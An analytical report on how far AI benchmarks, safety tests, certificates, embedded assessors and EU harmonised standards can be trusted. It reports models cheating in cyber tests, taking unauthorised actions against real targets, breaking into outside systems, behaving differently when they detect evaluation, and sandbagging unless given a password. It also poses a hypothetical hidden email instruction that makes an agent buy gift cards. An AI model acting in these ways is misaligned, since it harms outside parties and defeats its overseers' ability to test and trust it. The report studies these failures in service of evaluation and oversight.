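Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts excluded 77 more and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

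| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Authors took questions only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Authors give evidence that the benchmark measures what it names | 53.4% |
| Authors report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |

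Questions borrowed from exams for people are a typical problem. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that people can handle on paper, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

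The percentages in the review are approximate, because most articles had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same article they agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues conclude that nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area, but this is unsurprising given how many areas they reviewed. The 16 percent figure for statistics is more informative, since a reviewer can easily see whether an article reports a margin of error.

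The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it says little about the unpublished tests that government institutes use to look for dangerous abilities. Those tests have validity problems too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. A model that reaches the answer through a forbidden shortcut has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the testers wanted to measure.

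Conduct is harder to test than skill, because a model's answers about what it should do can differ from what it does. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, some models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious case in simulation. In the middle of a long task, six of the seven models tested often went ahead with an action that the same models called harmful to real people when asked directly. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. These models might have done well in a written test of whether they recognise harm.

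### Whether the testers found everything the model can do

"Elicitation" means getting a model to show its full ability. It takes good prompts, good tools, a large computing budget and many attempts. If Alder can carry out a particular attack in 5 percent of attempts, testers who try ten times have about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only failures and reporting that they found nothing. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that a model could do certain tasks but seldom did, because its best answers were among its least likely ones.

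How much a failed search proves depends on how often the same search would succeed if there were something to find. Suppose that before the test, experts think there is a 30 percent chance that Alder has a dangerous ability. Call the test's chance of detecting a real ability s, and assume it never raises a false alarm. If the testers find nothing, the chance that Alder has the ability anyway is

0.3 × (1 − s) / (0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7)

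If experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test then fails to find it, the chance falls to about 2 percent if the test detects the ability 95 percent of the time. If the test detects it only 60 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 15 percent, half the experts' original estimate. Both figures assume that the test never finds the ability in a model that lacks it. Test reports rarely give the detection rate.

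Researchers can estimate how likely an evaluation is to miss an ability by hiding one on purpose and seeing whether testers find it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. This is encouraging for evaluators who can retrain a model, but many outside evaluators can only send it prompts. An ability that researchers planted may also be easier to recover than one that arose by itself.

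A negative result can also become outdated quickly. AISI had two simulated environments for testing cyberattacks, and no model had completed the second, called Cooling Tower. In May 2026, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts, a month after the model's launch. The earlier results were still accurate for the older version but did not describe the newer one.

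Users also have much more time than testers. An evaluator may have two weeks with Alder before release, but afterwards many thousands of people can look for a prompt that works and share it. If the developer lets people download the model, they can also retrain it.

### Whether the questions were new to the model

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. Suppose Alder correctly answers 70 percent of questions it has never seen, but has memorised the answers to 40 of the 200 questions in a benchmark. It gets those 40 right along with 112 of the other 160, and scores 76 percent. Bean and colleagues warn that training data is likely to contaminate benchmarks in this way even when developers act in good faith.

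Contamination can occur even when the training data contains no exact copies of a benchmark's questions. When thousands of engineers spend years trying to raise their scores on a well-known benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit its questions. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

Because contamination raises scores, it matters most for tests in which a high score is reassuring. Memorising the answers to a chemistry test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But a model that has read about a famous test of honesty may pass it having learned little more than how to behave in that scenario.

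In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme to test models on secret data. Researchers contribute tasks and datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), the programme started with results from a single model and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but the plan's four phases have no dates. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that language tasks should follow.

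The programme is therefore too small, and its subjects too far from safety, to support a decision about releasing a model like Alder. It is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay away. Even when the questions are secret, a developer that submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has partly fitted the model to the questions without reading them. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for errors, whereas researchers could find the 24 faulty tasks in τ-bench because it was public.

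### Whether the model behaves the same way every time

The Princeton researchers whose letter to NIST criticised its draft guidance have since extended their study to 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues gave the models 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA as well as the 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. They measured consistency by taking the share of successful runs on each task, p, and averaging

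(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1 for it, and a model that succeeds half the time gets 0. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36, so the measure heavily penalises occasional failures.

Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability also includes how well a model copes with changed conditions and predicts its own failures. It improved moderately over 24 months on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction. Newer models broke task rules much less often, and their stated confidence was more accurate.

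Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one set of agent software for each, and another AI model judged the rule-breaking. They also turned off deliberate randomness where they could, so models may be even less consistent in ordinary use. They argue that the reliability a model needs depends on its role. A programmer who checks every suggestion can work with an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, but the same model may be unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

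Inconsistency can also hide serious misconduct. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. At that rate, there is a 79 percent chance of seeing no unauthorised actions in a single run, and about a 31 percent chance of seeing none in five runs.

### Whether the model behaves in use as it does in tests

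A model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replayed incident, but the newer models also mentioned more often that somebody might be testing them, which may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness of the test.

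*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, models from two Chinese companies, can also detect when they are being evaluated.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the company's figures for several models. Awareness of a test appeared to have shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, which a reader would need to know to correct the test results.

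*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, though one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

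*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model that seems to contradict this. Peralice took a task in which models tend to take forbidden shortcuts and added one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while its predecessor went only from 57 to 53 percent. But the line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the two results may be compatible. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

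Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points, because it can raise or lower a score and its effect may differ from one model to the next. They can instead make tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models using it considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did with the software it was based on. As models get better at spotting artificial details, evaluators will have to keep improving such tools.

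### How much a clean record proves

Even a test without any of these faults leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So p is about 3/n, which people call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.1 percent, as in the earlier example of the customer-service agent.

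If people use Alder a million times a day, a 0.1 percent failure rate means 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running each of 100 scenarios 30 times gives 3,000 trials, but if Alder does the same thing in every run of a scenario, the testers have only 100 independent observations, and the limit rises to 3 percent.

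The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose 2 percent of what people ask Alder is of a kind the testers never thought of, and Alder gets all of it wrong. It will fail 20,000 times a day despite its perfect test record. Attackers make matters worse because they don't choose their requests at random, but reuse any prompt they find that works.

Failure rates can differ enormously between settings. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs in the AISI test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports only four cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems, found in a search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. Each figure applies to a particular set of tasks rather than to the model in general, so a company that wants to predict failures among its customers needs to know what those customers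 will do.

### What tests do well

Tests are much better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling it out. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of its July test. That is enough to conclude that this can happen, even without knowing how often it would happen elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it believes it is in a simulation, partly because some models also believe this in real use.

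Tests can also rank models, even when the scores themselves are inaccurate, because many flaws in a test affect all models in a similar way. Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of one of its own incidents, and both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, though still at concerning rates. The comparison is fair only if the models are about equally likely to recognise the simulation.

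For the same reason, tests are good at catching regressions, which are changes for the worse after an update. If Alder's developer runs the same test in March and April and the score falls by ten points, something has probably gone wrong, even if the test is a poor measure of how well Alder works in actual use.

A claim that a model can't do something is sometimes well founded. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to help a model succeed at tasks far easier than the dangerous one, and it still fails, it almost certainly can't do the dangerous one either. This was a strong argument for releasing earlier models, but it gets weaker as models improve and the safety margin shrinks.

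| Claim about Alder | Can a test support it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It can find a certain kind of security flaw | Yes | One success is enough if people check that Alder didn't cheat |
| It cannot find that kind of flaw | Sometimes | Strong elicitation, and failure at much easier tasks |
| The April version is worse than the March version at this task | Yes | Same test set-up, and enough questions to rule out chance |
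| It reasons better than a rival | Partly | Only for the kinds of reasoning in the test, with fresh questions for both models |
| It makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 customer-service cases | Yes | About 3,000 independent, realistic cases without such an error, and no later change to the model |
| It will behave as well in use as it did in testing | Not by itself | Needs comparison with records from real use |
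| It is safe to release | Not by itself | Also depends on safeguards, on who will use it and on how much risk people accept |

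## What a certificate of conformity attests

Few customers can judge a model from its test results, so companies that sell AI often show them a certificate instead. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation. That certificate covers the company's procedures, not its models.

### Declarations, certifiers and accreditors

A company can also check itself and sign a declaration that it meets a standard. EU law lets toy makers do this if they fully follow harmonised standards, although the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that parents would not give children toys that only the manufacturer had certified as safe. Officials test some toys in shops and can order a recall, which gives the maker a reason to be honest. Nobody makes similar spot checks on most claims about foundation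 models.

An independent certificate depends on a chain of organisations. ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone. A certifier audits the company, and an accreditor reviews the certifier's files and watches some of its auditors at work. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman but did not audit Anthropic. The company normally pays the certifier, which pays the accreditor.

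An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor visiting the developer of Alder, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, would ask whether the company has an AI policy, who is responsible for it, how the company assesses risks, and whether managers act on problems. The auditor might also ask for proof that staff tested Alder before release. But the standard sets no minimum score for Alder, and the company decides how much risk to accept. The company also chooses the scope of the certificate, which may cover its chatbot but not its research laboratory.

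The AI-specific rules for certifiers came after the first certificates. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, on bodies that certify AI management systems, in July 2025, half a year after Anthropic's announcement. According to OIML's *International Standards on AI*, a list from the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology, ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for such certifiers. The general standard bars certifiers from consulting on the systems they certify, and requires a visit at least once a year and a full new audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know.

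A third document, ISO/IEC 42007, is still a draft. The deadline for comments, which OIML gives as 3 November 2026, has passed, but ISO and IEC have not yet published the standard. It offers guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems. A scheme sets out which requirements apply, what evidence counts, who may assess it and when the certificate expires. Someone could use ISO/IEC 42007 to design a certificate for a product built on Alder, but they would still have to find or write the requirements, including any pass marks.

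### Three hard cases

Suppose Alder's developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and releases a version of the model that helps people write malicious software. The certificate may still be accurate, because if the company assessed the risk, recorded it and had the right executive approve the release, it may have met the standard despite making a terrible decision. The certifier would have grounds to suspend the certificate if the company had skipped its own procedures, for example by releasing Alder before its staff had finished the required tests.

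Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, after the company had announced its certificate. The break-ins show how little a customer could have predicted from the certificate, but they don't show that Schellman made a mistake.

A company may also deceive its certifier. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and staff hid the industrial silicone. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

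The next difficulty is that models change between audits. If the developer updates Alder a week after the auditor's visit, the developer's management certificate remains valid as long as the developer handled the update properly. With monthly updates and yearly visits, about a dozen versions could come out before the auditor returns. A certificate for the model itself would expire with the next update if it named one version. If it named no version, it would cover models that nobody had assessed. A scheme could keep the certificate valid after minor repairs and end it after any further training, though developers would then argue over what counts as minor.

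METR, a non-profit evaluator, at least makes the dates of its assessment clear. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March, so anyone who reads it in December can see that the assessment is nine months old.

Finally, a customer may add tools that the assessor never saw. Suppose a travel agency connects Alder to its email and its company credit card. A stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards, and Alder buys them. The agency could have its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since the standard also applies to organisations that use AI. Both certificates might be valid even though nobody had tested Alder with the credit card.

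A scheme could certify particular combinations, such as the April version of Alder with permission to read email but not to spend money. This would be practical for common products but not for every customer's setup, because each customer can connect different tools and change them in an afternoon.

### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 AI companies began trying outside checks by embedded assessors, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal records and then publish a report instead of issuing a certificate.

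Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

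The first results came on 5 November. The work took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

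In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot record a finding like that, because a company either gets the certificate or doesn't.

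However, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to publish those conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The chair of a House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the information could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This is a serious reason not to publish the full report, but the committee could presumably have read it in confidence.

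OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

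The publication terms for two of the assessors are public in some detail. They appear below with METR's terms at Anthropic and the terms of an ordinary certificate.

| Assessment | What the assessors examine | What they publish | What the company can keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management procedures, within a scope the company chooses | The certificate and its scope | The audit report |
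| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own reports | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine control in training, tests and internal use | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Its own report | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |

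Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, get six weeks with a handful of models. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that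 no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Work on such standards has begun. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a document on minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum.

OpenAI's terms nonetheless give outside testers more freedom than they did a year ago. The contracts quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep confidential whatever they discovered using an unreleased model. Apollo Research and Transluce now write their own reports and may tell readers when a restriction affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

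These reports can go much deeper into a company's models than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. They are harder to compare, though, because each embedded assessor negotiates its own questions and access, while all ISO/IEC 42001 auditors work from the same published requirements. METR does not describe itself as an auditor. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

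### Evidence from other industries

A certificate or audit report is informative only if a company that falls short is much less likely to get a good one than a company that complies. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how badly audits can fail this test when companies choose and pay their auditors. The state required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit.

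They randomly assigned 473 plants either to the existing system or to a reformed one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- A second team measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The second team's measurements showed that 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

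A passing audit report was weak evidence that a plant complied with the limit. A regulator who knew only that 59 percent of plants broke the limit would have given any plant a 41 percent chance of complying. Auditors passed 93 percent of plants. Even if they passed every plant that complied, the chance that a plant with a pass complied was only 41/93, or 44 percent.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the same figures, a cut of that size would lower the share of plants with a false pass from 52 percent to about 10 percent, and a pass would then imply roughly an 80 percent chance of compliance. Plants under the reform also polluted less, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the incentives caused the false reporting, not a few dishonest firms.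 Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the second measurements.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code at first had no outside check. King and Lenox found that its members were improving more slowly than other firms. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. By then, the industry association required members to get outside certification.

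Certificates seem to have worked better for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. It closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001, since it prescribes how a company manages its effects on the environment without limiting pollution. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They adjusted for each facility's earlier record and for the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to seek certification. Such adjustments are less convincing than a randomised trial, and the facilities reported their own emissions.

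Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates chose and paid their certifiers, just as the plants in Gujarat did. The difference may be that they also faced government inspectors and had to publish their emissions, certified or not. This left certifiers with less to hide for their clients, and managers who adopted the standard could use it to avoid trouble with the regulator. ISO/IEC 42001 might help AI companies in the same modest way, but only where someone other than the certifier measures how their models behave.

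### Paying for independent assessors

The Gujarat reform is a useful yardstick for AI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat after the reform | Chance | A central pool | A second team, at random |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company | The company | The accreditor, for some audits |
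| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Outsiders, without most of the key evidence |
| Proposed US clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A pooled industry fee | A body under government oversight |

METR has handled the problem of payment better than most evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. But it still needs their permission for access, and its staff know that a company that dislikes a report could decline to invite them back.

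Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks less independent. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the developer and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

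The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from an industry fee and assign them to developers. This comes close to the first two parts of the Gujarat reform, and companies would no longer choose their own assessors.

Paying the fee would be voluntary, however, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required it to take part. There may also be too few qualified assessors to rotate. Only a handful of organisations can look for deception in the most capable models, whereas many firms have the skills to audit a chimney. Each new assessor that enters a developer's offices will also learn valuable secrets.

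The rest of the reform is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant, compare it with a legal limit and catch an auditor who had lied. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anything comparable is possible yet for the risk of losing control of AI. The paper, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because methods for measuring this risk are not settled and companies seldom make claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. If so, two honest assessors could study the same model and disagree, and a clearinghouse would not know which of them deserved the bonus.

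A certificate could start by attesting to facts that a second team can check: whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, whether it reported all the results, and whether the version it tested is the one it sells. An assessor would have no excuse for getting these wrong. A clearinghouse could re-examine a random sample of cases and pay assessors for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

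## How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

ISO/IEC 42001 certification and NIST's guidance on benchmarks are voluntary. But legislators can reward companies that follow a standard, buyers can require one in a contract, and judges can use one to decide whether a company was careless. Trade law can also require a country to base its own regulations on an international standard.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU AI Act

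Since the 1980s, EU legislators have set only the essential requirements for many products, such as toys and explosives, and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains for AI. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political* gives the Commission's estimate of more than 3,600 such standards in 30 years, in sectors with over €1.5 trillion of annual trade.

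The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this method to high-risk AI systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must have a quality management system. If the company follows the harmonised standard on quality management, an inspector who finds the system inadequate has to show why. The company may comply without following the standard, but then it has to prove that its system is good enough. According to *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* (Goodman, 2023), following the standard is the easiest and safest route in practice.

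For some products, whether the manufacturer follows a standard also determines who assesses the product. EU product law lets certain manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If no such standards or rules exist, the manufacturer has to use an outside assessor.

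### The code of practice for foundation models

The Act has separate rules for foundation models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, and developers of the most capable models also have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers of the most capable models may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

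| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts appointed by the Commission | CEN and CENELEC |
| What the Commission does | Publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate | Reviews it and cites it in the Official Journal |
| A company that follows it | Can use it to demonstrate compliance | Gets a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |
| A company that does not | Has to show that its own methods are adequate | Has to show that its own methods are adequate |

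Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign have the same legal duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and remained bound by the law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

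The original Act also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" (as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu), which might have extended the code to developers that had not signed it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed this power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The code is therefore likely to remain a convenient way of proving compliance, at least until a standard replaces it.

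### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission's first request, in May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to adopt the standards for high-risk systems. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for those systems were due to take effect, according to a Council of the EU presentation.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote and publish a draft directly once it passes its public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry will be addressed in the next version. Until then, the Commission may give legal effect to a text that still contains a mistake a national body spotted during the enquiry.

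The standard on quality management, EN 18286, came first. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, the Commission cited it, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It prescribes how a company works but sets no performance level for its AI.

Other standards are further behind. The draft on cybersecurity entered enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft on logging followed on 28 May, more than fifteen months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as 30 May 2027.

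The EU responded with the July amendments, which postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its reasons included late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Companies could legally have complied without any standards, but legislators decided that this would cost too much. The committees' delays therefore helped to postpone requirements that Parliament and the member states had already passed, although the rules on presumption of conformity don't give the committees this kind of influence.

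Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only bought time. She objects mainly that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the new timetable gives even supporters of the Act reason to worry. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears on time and takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have it about three months before the first rules apply.

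The Commission can write substitute rules, called common specifications, if standards are not delivered. In talks on product law in general, the Council of the EU has insisted that they serve only as a fallback.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The amendments instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

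### Two rulings on harmonised standards

The EU's Court of Justice first had to decide the legal status of a harmonised standard in a dispute over cracks in a Dublin youth centre. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent about €1.5 million on repairs and blamed crushed stone from Irish Asphalt that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard based on a European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard.

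In 2016 the Court of Justice of the EU held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because a standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but at the Commission's request, under its supervision and within limits set by legislation. The court also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle a builder's claim against its stone supplier, because Irish contract law determined whether the stone was good enough to sell. Similarly, a company that follows a harmonised AI standard could satisfy the AI Act and still lose a lawsuit to a customer.

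People have a strong case for being able to read a standard that is part of the law. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024 because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

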